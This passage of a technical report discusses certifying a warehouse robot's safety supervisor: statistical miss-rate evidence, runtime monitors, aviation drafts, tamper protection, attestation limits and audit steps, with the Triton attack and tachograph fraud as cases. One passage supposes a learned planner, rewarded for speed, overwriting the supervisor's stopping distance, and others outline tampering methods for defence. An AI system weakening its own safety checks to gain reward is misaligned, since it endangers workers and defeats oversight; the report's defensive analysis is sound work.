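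A limit of 1 miss in 10,000 would require at least 9,999 recorded people, and with exactly that number the threshold would be the lowest score among them. One badly lit recording could then set the threshold so low that the supervisor treats many shelves as people. Kapoor and colleagues report a milder trade-off between misses and false alarms in a simulated driving task. The conformal threshold raised the share of real events detected from 83% to 93% but lowered the share of detections that were correct from 87% to 79%.

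A detector of unfamiliar inputs can warn when camera images no longer resemble the training data. One method compresses images from successful runs, groups them into clusters and measures how far each new image is from the nearest cluster. Another learns how common different images are and flags the rare ones. Kapoor and colleagues compared both with their own method on three simulated robot tasks, using a score that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The clustering method averaged 0.751 and the second method 0.790. The second method scored 0.992 on one task, while clustering scored 0.585 on the hardest, sorting blocks into boxes.

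A detector that flags unfamiliar images may flag harmless ones, such as an image of a newly painted floor, and the network can still miss a person in an ordinary image. The detector's warning is a good reason to slow the robot down, but the detector does not justify a lower figure for the miss rate unless the manufacturer has measured how many misses it catches.

### Monitors that gather evidence during use

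A manufacturer can also check a learned safety argument while the machine runs. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for machines subject to random disturbances. The barrier function gives higher values to more dangerous states and must be at least 1 in every unsafe state. Its value may rise by chance as the machine runs, but not on average. If this condition holds everywhere, a machine that starts in a state with a value of 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

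When the barrier function is learned, the condition its certificate relies on may be false. The monitor works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the barrier value will rise. The stake grows when the value rises and shrinks when it falls. If the certificate is valid, the bets are fair at best, so the stake has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. An alarm at 10 therefore limits false alarms to 10% of runs, however often the monitor checks. In the simplest version, the stake is the current barrier value divided by the starting value. A machine that starts at a barrier value of 0.05 triggers the alarm at 0.5, but one that starts at 0.2 triggers it only at 2, which may be too late. Cao and colleagues therefore adjust the size of each bet to the recent trend in the value.

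The tests used a robot arm whose controller turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Some runs included faults, such as rotated commands or a force pushing the hand. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs, compared with 19 when the monitor's alarms stopped the arm. The monitor raised no alarms in the runs without faults, and each check took 0.43 milliseconds on average.

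This experiment used an alarm setting that reacts early, which raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard setting, 40 runs still ended outside the workspace. In some runs the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. More importantly, the method limits only false alarms, not missed dangers, so it can support a claim about needless stops but not the robot's limit of 1 miss in 10,000.

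The monitor in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) directly calculates the risk of a violation within a fixed number of steps. It uses a Markov model, which lists the possible situations and the probability of moving from one to another. In one example, an aircraft approaches a runway that ground vehicles may cross. Because the probabilities are estimated from a limited number of simulated runs, the robust version stores a range for each. The probability that a vehicle turns onto the runway might be stored as 5% to 15%, for instance. The monitor then uses whichever values within the ranges give the highest risk.

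In a test with two robots, a model with single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half the cases, while the robust model almost always overestimated it. The guarantee holds only if the true probabilities lie within the ranges and the model contains all the relevant situations. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some variables in a simple test based on snakes and ladders, the robust model also underestimated some risks. The method has so far been practical only for small models. With 10,760 situations, all the methods tested gave poor estimates, and with 21,520 the experiment did not finish within 12 hours.

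### A failure limit set by an authority

Levy and Perl propose separating the choice of an acceptable risk from the test of whether a system meets it. An authority first publishes the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand, such as glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. The developer must then show with a statistical test that the system stays below the limit.

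The test, called RoMA, takes an image that the network classifies correctly and creates many randomly altered versions of it. For each version, it records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. If these values follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often a wrong answer would exceed a chosen confidence level. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for randomly chosen images of one category, such as pedestrians, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. Both tools work without access to the network's internals, so an auditor can repeat the test after every update.

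An earlier study by Levy and others compared RoMA with exact counts on small ACAS Xu networks. The results differed by less than 1%, and RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. That accuracy is impressive for an estimate but too coarse for the robot, whose total allowance for misses is 0.01%.

gRoMA's margin for sampling error, calculated with Hoeffding's inequality, is also very large. Showing at 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 230 million images, even if the measured rate is zero. A plain series of tests without a miss would need about 46,000. For the limit of one in a billion in Levy and Perl's braking example, gRoMA would need 2.3 billion billion images, which would take over 70 million years to test at one per millisecond. The example describes the procedure but reports no measured results. It also compares a limit per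 hour of operation with a probability per disturbed image, which are different quantities.

gRoMA starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, and its result is the probability that a disturbance turns a correct answer into a wrong one. It therefore leaves out people whom the network misses in the original photographs. An authority that wants to limit missed people has to count those misses as well.

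A change in conditions can invalidate a certificate even if the network stays the same. Suppose the robot's camera misses 1 person in 20,000 in normal light and 1 in 250 in glare. If glare occurs 1% of the time, the overall rate is about 0.9 in 10,000, just within the limit. If the warehouse then installs a skylight and glare rises to 5%, the rate becomes about 2.5 in 10,000. The monitor Levy and Perl suggest, which triggers the fallback when conditions leave the certified range, would miss this change because glare was already within that range. The operator would also have to keep measuring how often each condition occurs.

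Correlated failures are harder to deal with, because the planner and the supervisor may have trouble detecting the same people, even with separate cameras. Suppose such people appear in 1 of 5,000 test images and the supervisor misses half of them. Its miss rate is then 1 in 10,000, which just meets the limit, so it passes. But if a tenth of the planner's unsafe commands involve these people, the supervisor misses 1 in 20 unsafe commands, which is 500 times the limit. Testing more images of the same kind would not reveal this. The sample has to consist of situations in which the planner makes mistakes.

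The first half of the proposal is still worth adopting. It requires an authority to choose a number in public before anyone sees the test results. Levy and Perl note that no major jurisdiction has yet done this for AI. RoMA can help a developer find weak spots, but a regulator should not accept its result as proof that a supervisor meets its integrity target.

### The position of aviation authorities

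Aviation has gone furthest in writing rules for learned components, but the main documents are still drafts. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a new version of its AI guidance in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), the agency also planned a 2026 proposal that would apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation. EASA's September 2026 overview does not mention its publication.

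EASA divides AI into levels from 0, where it only processes information, to 3, where it acts with little or no human intervention. A learned supervisor that brakes with nobody watching would belong at level 3. EASA expects an applicant to define the system's task and operating limits, show how the training data were selected and labelled, and demonstrate that the model copes with new and disturbed inputs. The applicant must also explain how it will detect declining performance after approval. These requests are sensible for any industry, but they do not specify how low the miss rate must be. The recommendations by Agogino and colleagues for NASA do not specify this either, and they mainly cover networks that stop learning before they enter service.

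SAE and EUROCAE are jointly developing a standard for learned components, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, which was still unfinished in November 2026. They opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025) and were then aiming to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed it as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* sets a target of June 2027 for a supporting report and for an analysis of gaps concerning reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A manufacturer can use the drafts to organise its evidence, but cannot yet claim compliance with a finished standard.

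### Comparing the methods

| Method | Guarantee | Scale | Suitability as certification evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a rule and program without learning | The rule holds in every case the assumptions allow | Small supervisors | Strong, with measurements that support the assumptions |
| Network verification with a few measured inputs | No forbidden output anywhere in the region | Proved for ACAS Xu, with 13,000 parameters per network | Strong for a learned decision rule, if the region covers every relevant state |
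| Local robustness of an image network | Small changes to one picture do not alter the answer | Competition problems with up to 138 million parameters, not all necessarily solved | Weak, because it does not show recognition |
| Random testing | An upper limit on the miss rate, at a stated confidence | Any network, but strict limits need many tests | Main evidence for learned perception, if the tests resemble real demands |
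| Proofs combined with testing | A failure limit for the whole system | Simulated braking system and drone | Good, if the sensor guarantees hold |
| Conformal prediction | An average miss rate for cases like the recorded ones | Any network, with at least 9,999 recordings for 1 miss in 10,000 | Useful for setting thresholds |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Usually none | Any network | An extra reason to slow down or stop |
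| Monitoring of a learned barrier function | A limit on false alarms, none on missed dangers | Less than a millisecond per check on a robot arm | Supporting evidence after approval |
| Robust Markov model | A cautious risk estimate, if the model is complete and its ranges are correct | Poor results at about 10,000 situations | Suitable for small, well-understood systems |
| RoMA and gRoMA | An estimate of how often disturbances cause errors | Any network, but about 230 million images for 1 in 10,000 | Useful in development, insufficient alone |

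## Protecting the supervisor against tampering and testing the protection

A proof or test result applies to the supervisor that the manufacturer submitted, but someone may alter the one in the warehouse after it arrives. If the shift manager has a technician reduce the stopping distance set for full speed from 1.5 metres to 1.0, then in the worst case sensor error and delay use up half of that metre, and the robot hits the shelf at 1.4 metres per second.

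### Who might interfere, and why

Because tamper resistance depends on the attacker, the manufacturer should begin with a list of everyone who might interfere.

Owners and managers often know about tampering. In DGUV's survey, 50.7% of respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware that staff had defeated a safeguard. Where superiors tolerated this at least sometimes, respondents estimated that staff had defeated the safeguards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% where superiors did not tolerate it. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports an estimate that such tampering causes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany.

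Manufacturers also defeat safeguards. About a fifth of DGUV's respondents had seen a manufacturer's employees do so while installing or servicing a machine. Some reported that the machine had arrived with a substitute actuator, a part that makes a guard's switch register an open guard as closed. A robot manufacturer could also ship a faster, unaudited version, or write software that behaves differently under test.

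A remote attacker can alter many robots at once without access to the warehouse. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a slide presentation from an industry body for secure chips, rates remote attacks on connected devices as much more important than physical ones.

The learned planner can interfere with the supervisor without any motive. Suppose its training rewards fast deliveries and it can write to the memory that holds the stopping distance. Any action that happens to shorten the distance then brings more reward, and training makes that action more frequent.

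| Who | Likely reason | Possible interference | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Needless stops | Covering the sensor | Sensor checks and a limit on needless stops |
| Owner or shift manager | More deliveries per hour | Ordering a shorter stopping distance | Settings that nobody on site can loosen |
| Maintenance contractor | Faster repairs | Bridging a relay or leaving a test mode on | A motor that needs coded permission, and a test mode that expires |
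| Remote attacker | Extortion or sabotage | Loading altered software | Isolation from the network and signed software |
| Manufacturer | Sales, or hiding a defect | Shipping an unaudited version | A second signature from an outside body |
| Learned planner | None needed | Overwriting a setting in shared memory | A separate processor or a verified partition |

### Protecting the program and its settings

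A separate processor, or a verified kernel on a shared one, keeps the planner out of the supervisor's memory. People can still change the supervisor through its settings, which need as much protection as its program. If the stopping distance is in an ordinary configuration file, anyone who can edit the file can change the braking rule without touching the program. The supervisor should accept only settings that the manufacturer has signed, and its program should reject any stopping distance shorter than the proven one. Staff could have a separate control that lengthens the distance, for example when the floor is dusty.

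A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given file. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and changing a single bit of the file makes the check fail. In secure boot, a small program in read-only memory checks the signature on the supervisor's program each time the robot starts, before running it, and the motor stays off if the check fails.

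Secure boot shows only who signed a program, so it would start a signed supervisor even if its distance calculation were faulty. It would also start an old version with a known weakness, because the old signature is still valid. To block old versions, the processor needs a version counter that can only go up, and it must refuse any program whose version number is lower than the counter.

Anyone who steals the signing key can produce software that every robot accepts. The manufacturer should keep the key in a device that computes signatures but never releases the key, and require several employees to approve each signature, for instance any three out of five. This stops a single dishonest employee but not the company's management, so the robot could also require a second signature from the outside body that audited the release. The auditor should also compare the signing device's records with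 the list of approved releases, since any extra signature may belong to an unaudited version.

### Making the machine depend on its supervisor

If the supervisor controls the motor through an ordinary relay, a contractor can bypass every signature with a piece of wire. The robot already stops when the supervisor no longer renews the motor's permission to run, but if that permission is only a steady voltage, a wire can supply the same voltage.

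A coded permission is much harder to imitate. The supervisor and the electronics that power the motor share a secret key. Twenty times a second, the supervisor increases a counter and sends it with a code computed from the counter and the key. The motor electronics cut the power if the code is wrong, the counter repeats or the next message is late, so neither a wire nor a recording of earlier messages will keep the robot moving. But a technician who replaces a broken supervisor must pair the new one with the motor electronics, and the pairing procedure needs to be as well protected as software loading.

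A numbered physical seal across the supervisor's housing takes seconds to cut, but it reveals tampering if someone regularly compares its number with a record kept elsewhere. Seals belong on the sensor mounting and the cables too, because an attacker can tilt the distance sensor upwards without opening the housing.

The supervisor should also log every change of software or settings, every use of the service port and every period without contact with the motor. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so that changing or deleting an old entry leaves a mismatch. Someone who controls the supervisor could still recompute the hashes, so the robot should send the latest one to an outside server every hour. An attacker can then rewrite at most the last hour of entries without leaving a mismatch. The server should also raise an alarm when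 a working robot stops reporting.

### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers installed malware called Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The controllers, Triconex devices made by Schneider Electric, were meant to shut the plant down safely in an emergency. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers reached the controllers through the operating company's office and plant networks, and the malware gave them complete remote control of the safety system. They could have prevented a shutdown when the plant needed one. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

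By luck, bugs in the malware caused several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant shut down automatically. Investigators looking into the shutdown found the malware. The attackers had used it in June and again in August, so a safety system can be under attack for weeks while it appears to work normally.

Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, which cites the security company Dragos, gives two causes of the attack. The safety system was connected to the plant's operations network, against recommended practice, and someone had left the controller's physical key switch in the position that allows programming. Staff who have to restore a protection by hand after each repair will eventually leave it off. The FBI recommends regular audits of the keys and an alarm whenever the switch is in the programming position. The robot's programming mode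 should require a physical action, limit the robot to walking pace or less, and end automatically after a few minutes.

The FBI also recommends a one-way connection for programs that need data from a safety system. The robot's supervisor could send its log through such a connection without being reachable from the warehouse network.

Triton altered software in the controllers' working memory. A start-up check of the stored program can't detect later changes in memory, so the robot's supervisor should also compare its running program with the approved one at regular intervals. It is better for separate hardware to make this comparison, because malware that controls the processor may falsify the result.

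After the August attack, the attackers broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded. Audit documents describing a supervisor's weak points would be equally useful to an attacker, so they need protection too.

### Grading resistance with Common Criteria

"Tamper-proof" is too vague for a certificate. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, instead grades the attacker a product can resist. The evaluation manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), calls this grade the attack potential and calculates it from five factors:

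- the time needed to find and carry out the attack
- general technical expertise
- knowledge of the particular product
- the window of opportunity, meaning how much access the attacker needs
- equipment

Each factor earns points, and a higher total means a harder attack. The table scores an attempt to shorten the robot's stopping distance through the service port. In the original design, the technician only has to connect a laptop and enter a new number. If the settings need a signature, the attacker has to defeat the signature check in the supervisor's hardware. The levels for this harder attack are assumptions that an evaluator would have to confirm by testing.

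| Factor | Possible points | Without signatures | With signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 to 19 | Under a day: 0 | Two weeks to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | 0 to 8 | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Product knowledge | 0 to 11 | Restricted service manual: 3 | Restricted design details: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 to 10 | One robot for under a day: 1 | One robot for under a month: 4 |
| Equipment | 0 to 9 | Service laptop: 0 | Specialised laboratory tools: 4 |
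| **Total** | | **7** | **21** |

An attacker with the lowest potential, called Basic, can carry out an attack that scores fewer than 10 points, so the original design gets no rating. A product resists a Basic attacker if its easiest attack scores 10 to 13 points. The threshold for resisting an Enhanced-Basic attacker is 14 points, for Moderate 20 and for High 25. With signatures, this attack would score high enough for resistance to a Moderate attacker.

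The robot as a whole might still get no rating. Bridging a relay with a wire totals 4 points, because it takes less than a day and requires ordinary tools and proficiency with electrical equipment, but no inside knowledge. Since the easiest successful attack determines the grade, signatures don't improve it until the manufacturer also prevents this bypass with a coded permission.

A high score can also drop sharply once an expert has worked out the attack. If the expert sells a small device that shortens the stopping distance automatically, a buyer can repeat the attack without expertise or inside knowledge. GlobalPlatform's presentation shows that the smart-card industry scores finding an attack separately from repeating it. An auditor should request both scores for a robot sold in large numbers.

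According to the Common Criteria manual, its point values have not been mathematically proved, and evaluators may need to adjust them for particular technologies. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, is a separate guide for equipment in a protective housing. The scores also become outdated. The manual notes that software can substitute for an attacker's time. A technician with a capable AI model may now find in days a weakness that would once have taken an expert months. The auditor should score attacks based on the tools available at the time of the audit and rescore them regularly.

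### Two other grading systems

FIPS 140-3 is a US standard for cryptographic modules, the components that store keys and compute signatures. Level 1 requires production-grade parts but little physical protection. Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as seals. Level 3 requires a stronger enclosure, and the module must erase unprotected keys when someone opens a cover. A level 4 module must detect attempts to penetrate its enclosure from any direction and protect itself against abnormal voltage and temperature. For the robot, a FIPS certificate could cover the chip that holds the supervisor's key, but it wouldn't show whether someone can tilt the distance sensor or bridge the relay.

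IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, covers the installation around the chip. It divides a plant into zones and controls the connections between them. Each zone gets a target security level:

| Level | Attacker the zone should resist |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes a violation casually or by accident |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources and general skills |
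| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | A highly motivated attacker with sophisticated means and extensive resources |

The standard distinguishes the level a component can provide from the level an installation achieves. A controller capable of level 3 does not give a plant level 3 protection if staff connect it to the wrong network or leave its key in the programming position. For a warehouse robot, the regulator could require level 3 for the supervisor's zone, a rated module for the supervisor's keys, and a Common Criteria score for every attack on the complete machine. These grades are not interchangeable, so the auditor should reject a submission that offers one in place of another.

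### Testing the protection

Common Criteria's evaluators take the role of an attacker with the stated potential. For the lowest grade, they search public sources for known weaknesses and test whether these work on the product. For the highest, they go through all the design documents methodically. The manual's checklist includes leftover debugging tools, editable configuration files, full logs, changed dates and floods of network traffic. Applied to the robot, it leads to tests such as these:

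| Attempt | Result the auditor should see |
|---|---|
| Write a new stopping distance from the planner's computer | The setting does not change |
| Load a program with one altered byte | The motor stays off |
| Load an old version with a valid signature | The supervisor refuses it |
| Replace the supervisor with a relay that is always closed | The motor stays off |
| Cut the power during an update | The robot starts with a complete approved version or stays still |
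| Fill the log and set the clock back | Earlier entries survive, and the server receives an alarm |
| Connect a debugging tool | The tool cannot read or change the program |
| Flood every connection with messages | The supervisor still completes a check every 0.05 seconds |

Someone who did not design the protection should test it. The tests should use a production robot, because prototypes often have debugging connections that the manufacturer intends to disable later. The auditor should also give a maintenance technician a day, a service laptop and permission to try anything, because a specialist laboratory may overlook a shortcut that technicians use every week.

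### The EU's experience with tachographs

The EU has decades of experience with tachographs, which are legally required and which vehicle owners have reason to tamper with. A tachograph records a lorry's speed and distance and its driver's working time. It is not a safety supervisor because it only records, but a haulier who falsifies the record can keep a tired driver on the road. According to CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS's *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2023), analogue tachographs became mandatory in 1986 and digital ones in new vehicles in 2006.

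The European Union's 2014 tachograph regulation requires tachographs to have a security certificate before approval and to undergo vulnerability tests at least every two years. Only approved workshops and vehicle manufacturers may install or repair the device. They must seal its connections, including the one between the motion sensor and the gearbox. Every two years, a workshop inspects the seals and looks for traces of manipulation. Authorities audit the workshops' procedures every two years and inspect at least 10% of workshops unannounced each year. The regulation also bans the sale of devices for manipulating tachographs and prohibits hauliers from giving drivers incentives to misuse them.

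The vehicle unit, the part of the device in the cab that stores the records, must resist an attacker with High attack potential, the highest grade. Germany's information security office certified the security requirements that set this grade (BSI, 2021).

Fraud has persisted anyway. In November 2026, Spanish police stopped a lorry whose tachograph records showed no speeding. The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026) reports that someone had reprogrammed the tachograph to record false speeds and distances, and that the lorry could reach 96.7 kilometres per hour, against a limit of 90. The police could discover this because they had an independent record of the correct settings from the tachograph's last official check, and the current settings didn't match.

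In Germany, police found a hidden switch in a lorry first registered less than two weeks earlier. Trans.info's *Routine roadside check in Germany ends with €30,000 fine* describes how the switch made the tachograph record rest time and a speed of zero while the lorry was moving. Because the vehicle appeared stationary, its anti-lock brakes and stability control also switched off. Police had caught the same company with an identical manipulation that July, which evidently had not deterred it.

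Some attacks need even less skill. In May 2026, police near Athens arrested a truck driver who had attached a magnet to the motion sensor, according to Zougla's *Συνελήφθη οδηγός φορτηγού για «πειραγμένο» ταχογράφο* (2026). The magnet stopped the tachograph from recording and disabled the speed limiter. The police examined record sheets, which suggests an older analogue tachograph.

These cases don't show how common tampering is, because police count only what they find. Czech police describe deliberate interference as frequent, according to iDNES.cz's *Policie vybírala u cizích řidičů kamionů mastné kauce pro různá porušení předpisů*. The cases also show that an attacker can falsify the sensor's signal or the settings instead of breaking the unit's cryptography. A grade for the unit in the cab doesn't cover such attacks. The robot's evaluation should therefore cover the distance sensor,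 the wheel sensor and the cables as well as the supervisor's processor.

The EU has responded by adding independent evidence. Newer tachographs compare motion sensor data with satellite positions, and a conflict triggers a warning. They can also transmit signs of tampering to roadside equipment while the lorry is moving, including the latest attempted security breach, power interruptions and the dates of the last two calibrations. Officers use these data to choose which lorries to stop, but the law does not allow automatic fines based on them. CORTE et al. report that the EU also replaced seals certified by their own manufacturers with independently certified ones.

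A regulator could use the same system for robots. Each robot would send its software version, settings and last seal inspection to an inspector at the warehouse door. The inspector could then examine the suspicious robots and a few others chosen at random.

### Checking what a robot is running

An inspector first needs to know what the audited program looks like as machine code. The manufacturer gives the auditor the source code, the compiler version and all settings, and the auditor builds the program on a separate computer. If the build is reproducible, the auditor and the manufacturer get identical files. Making a build reproducible takes some preparation, because build tools often insert the date or folder names, or process files in a varying order. If the files match, the auditor knows that the program came from the audited source code. Both parties could still have used the same faulty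 compiler, so a reproducible build does not replace the evidence about the compiler.

The auditor then publishes the file's hash in a list that nobody can alter without detection. Owners, inspectors and workers' representatives can check a robot against this list. The settings need a published hash too. Otherwise the shift manager's robot would pass the check, since its program is the approved one and only the stopping distance has changed.

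Attestation makes the comparison possible from a distance:

1. When the robot starts, the boot program computes the hashes of the supervisor's program and settings and stores them in a security chip.
2. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with a key that belongs only to this robot.
4. The inspector's computer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published list.

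The random number prevents someone from replaying a report made before the tampering. But the report describes the software the boot program measured at start-up, so it would miss a later change in working memory like the one Triton made. It also cannot show that a sensor has been tilted or a relay bridged.

Physical spot checks cover these gaps. An inspector picks robots at random, reads the program directly from the supervisor's memory and examines the seals. Then the robot drives towards a foam block at full speed while an external instrument measures when it brakes. This test exposes a wrong stopping distance whether the cause is the program, the settings or the sensor.

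The number of robots an inspector should check depends on how small a share of disabled supervisors the inspection needs to detect. If 10% of a large fleet has a disabled supervisor, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one such robot. If only 1% does, the inspector needs to sample about 300 robots for a 95% chance. The robot's failure budget is far stricter, because disabled supervisors on 1 robot in 10,000 would use all of it. Showing with 95% confidence that the share is no higher than that would take about 30,000 random checks that find no disabled supervisors.

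Spot checks alone therefore cannot show that tampering stays within the target, though they can deter owners and expose widespread abuse. The main protection has to come from a motor that won't run without its supervisor and from daily attestation on every robot.

### The limits of hardware attestation

Attestation depends on keeping the chip's key secret. In 2025, researchers found ways to extract such keys from the protected areas of widely used server processors. SecurityWeek reports that in one attack, called TEE.fail, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology placed a device between the processor and its memory and used the recorded traffic to obtain secret keys. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can produce a convincing report for software that isn't running in the protected area. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the work extended an earlier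 attack on older memory to newer server processors.

The attack requires physical access and control of the operating system's kernel. A cloud company can make physical access difficult for outsiders. But Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, points out that physical access is the threat this hardware is supposed to withstand. The objection is especially serious for the robot because its owner is on the list of attackers and can keep it in a workshop for weeks.

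These results do not mean that every attestation chip is broken, because the robot's small processor can keep its program and keys in internal memory, where a device on an external memory connection cannot record them. Other physical attacks may still work, so the manufacturer should have a laboratory test the specific chip. The auditor should treat a valid attestation report as strong evidence that no remote attacker has tampered with the supervisor, but as weaker evidence that an owner with laboratory help has not.

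Giving each robot its own key limits the damage if one is stolen. An owner who extracts a robot's key can then falsify only that robot's reports, whereas one successful laboratory attack on a shared key would compromise the whole fleet. The manufacturer also needs a way to revoke individual keys, and inspectors should watch for reports that use the same key from two places.

### Locking the software and patching it quickly

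Strict control over software makes tampering harder, but it also delays fixes for known weaknesses. Under the 2014 regulation, a tachograph manufacturer must notify the approval authority before changing any software or hardware. The authority may then extend the approval or require new certificates.

Even an approved patch can take a long time to reach devices. In 2026, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre listed tachographs from two manufacturers that must have their software updated by workshops. Its *Mandatory security software updates* gives start dates of 15 July and 1 September, but the update is due only at the next periodic inspection or at first installation. Inspections may be two years apart, so if they are evenly spread, about half of the vulnerable devices could remain unpatched a year after the start date.

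Cost also delays security updates. Trans.info's *Mandatory tachograph security updates are coming. But who should pay?* reports that Stoneridge pays for its updates, while AUMOVIO, formerly part of Continental, requires a paid voucher. Transport associations object that their members bought approved devices and should not have to pay to repair them. They have a strong case, because owners who have to pay for each security update have a reason to postpone it. Before approving a device, the regulator should decide who will pay for updates throughout its service life. The European Union sets a normal service life of 15 years for tachograph vehicle units.

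Controllers can remain vulnerable long after a fix is released if old versions stay in use. Schneider Electric released a corrected controller version in June 2018, after the Triton attack of August 2017, but the FBI warned in 2022 that vulnerable older versions were still running.

The robot's design can reduce the conflict. Its braking program needs few changes, while networking software often needs urgent repairs. If the manufacturer puts all network communication on the planner's computer, it can patch that software within hours without changing the supervisor. The auditor should confirm that such a patch cannot affect the stopping distance, the motor's permission or the log.

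The manufacturer and the outside body should agree in advance on an emergency procedure for urgent faults in the supervisor. A patch would still need both signatures, but the reviewer would examine only the changed code, rerun the proofs and repeat the tests that the change could affect. Until the patch is ready, the manufacturer could send a signed instruction that only makes the robot safer, such as one that limits its speed to 0.5 metres per second or disables a service port. The supervisor can accept such restrictions quickly because they cannot loosen the braking rule. They can still halt a warehouse, so a remote attacker would have reason to forge one.

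A hurried patch may introduce a new fault, and the version counter then prevents a return to the previous program. The manufacturer can re-sign the old code under a higher version number, but this restores the weakness that the patch removed. The auditor should ask the manufacturer to demonstrate this recovery on a few robots before the first emergency, and to measure how long it takes to reach the whole fleet.

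## Carrying out the audit

An audit of the warehouse robot would take months, and one late change to the program can invalidate most of the results. The auditor should therefore begin with quick checks that could end the audit early, and start the long tests only once the program is final.

| Step | Why it comes here |
|---|---|
| 1. Review the claims | Nobody can pass or fail a test against a vague claim |
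| 2. Check the assumptions on the real robot | A few days of measurements can show that the proofs describe a different machine |
| 3. Rerun the proofs | This takes little time, and any error it exposes will change the program |
| 4. Build the program independently | The build ties the proofs to one exact file, which all later tests use |
| 5. Inject faults, then run random demands | A few hundred faults can expose a design error before the auditor spends weeks on demands |
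| 6. Try to tamper with the robot | Attacks can damage robots, and the auditor needs the approved file to see whether an attack changed anything |
| 7. Sample robots in the field | Only robots at work show how owners treat them, and the auditor needs the earlier results for comparison |
| 8. Write up the findings and decide | The decision depends on every result, including repeats after a fix |

If the manufacturer changes the program in response to a finding, the auditor returns to step 3. After a change to the brakes, the sensors or the top speed, the auditor returns to step 1, because the change may alter the claims.

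Suppose the manufacturer has now corrected the robot. Its supervisor has no learned components, allows for acceleration before the brakes take hold, and treats every obstacle as a person walking towards the robot. At full speed, the robot therefore brakes when an obstacle is 3.4 metres away.

### Fault injection

Random demands rarely occur while a part is broken, so the auditor has to cause faults deliberately, which is called fault injection. The auditor writes down the expected response to a chosen fault, causes that fault in a running machine, and compares the actual response with the written one.

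The worst moment for a fault is when the fully loaded robot is at top speed and a dummy moving towards it has just come within 3.4 metres, which leaves no margin. Each reading the supervisor loses shrinks the gap by 0.18 metres, 0.1 from the robot's movement and 0.08 from the dummy's.

| Fault | How the auditor causes it | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen sensor | Keeps sending the last distance reading | At the next reading, the supervisor sees that the sensor's message counter has not advanced, and brakes |
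| Delayed message | Holds back the supervisor's permission to the motor | The motor electronics cut the power as soon as the message is late, and ignore it if it arrives afterwards |
| Lost power | Disconnects the supervisor, then the whole robot | Springs apply the brakes, and the robot stays still when the power returns |
| Overloaded processor | Floods every connection while the program runs its slowest path | Each check still finishes within 0.05 seconds, or the hardware timer cuts off the motor |
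| Contradictory commands | Has the planner order full speed while the supervisor or a remote control orders a stop | The robot stops, whichever command arrives last |

With the dummy this close, the robot must stop in all five cases. The brakes must engage within 0.2 seconds, and the robot must be still within 1.2 seconds. It may restart only when a person presses reset.

A frozen sensor can be harder to detect if it keeps sending an old distance with new counter values. The supervisor cannot treat every constant distance as a fault, because the distance also stays constant when another robot drives ahead at the same speed. A second sensor that works on a different principle would expose the problem.

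The auditor should also delay the permission message by slightly less than the limit and confirm that the robot keeps driving. A robot that halts at every small delay would soon exceed its limit on needless stops.

Some faults have no visible effect. For example, if one of two relays welds shut, the other can still cut off the motor. The robot must report the fault and prevent a restart, because nothing would stop it if the second relay also failed.

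### How many demands support a claim

Fault injection shows how the robot responds to known faults, but not how often its supervisor misses an ordinary demand. If the supervisor misses a share p of demands, the probability that it handles n independent demands without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor finds the p at which this probability falls to 5%. A medical paper, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, gives this value exactly as 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

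For large n this is almost equal to 3/n. Winkler, Smith and Fryback call this approximation the Rule of Three in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Setting 3/n equal to 1 in 10,000 gives 30,000 demands. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) list the same figure in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, and 46,000 for 99% confidence.

A single miss changes the result considerably:

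| Misses | Upper limit after 30,000 demands | Demands needed to show 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.6 in 10,000 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 2.1 in 10,000 | 63,000 |

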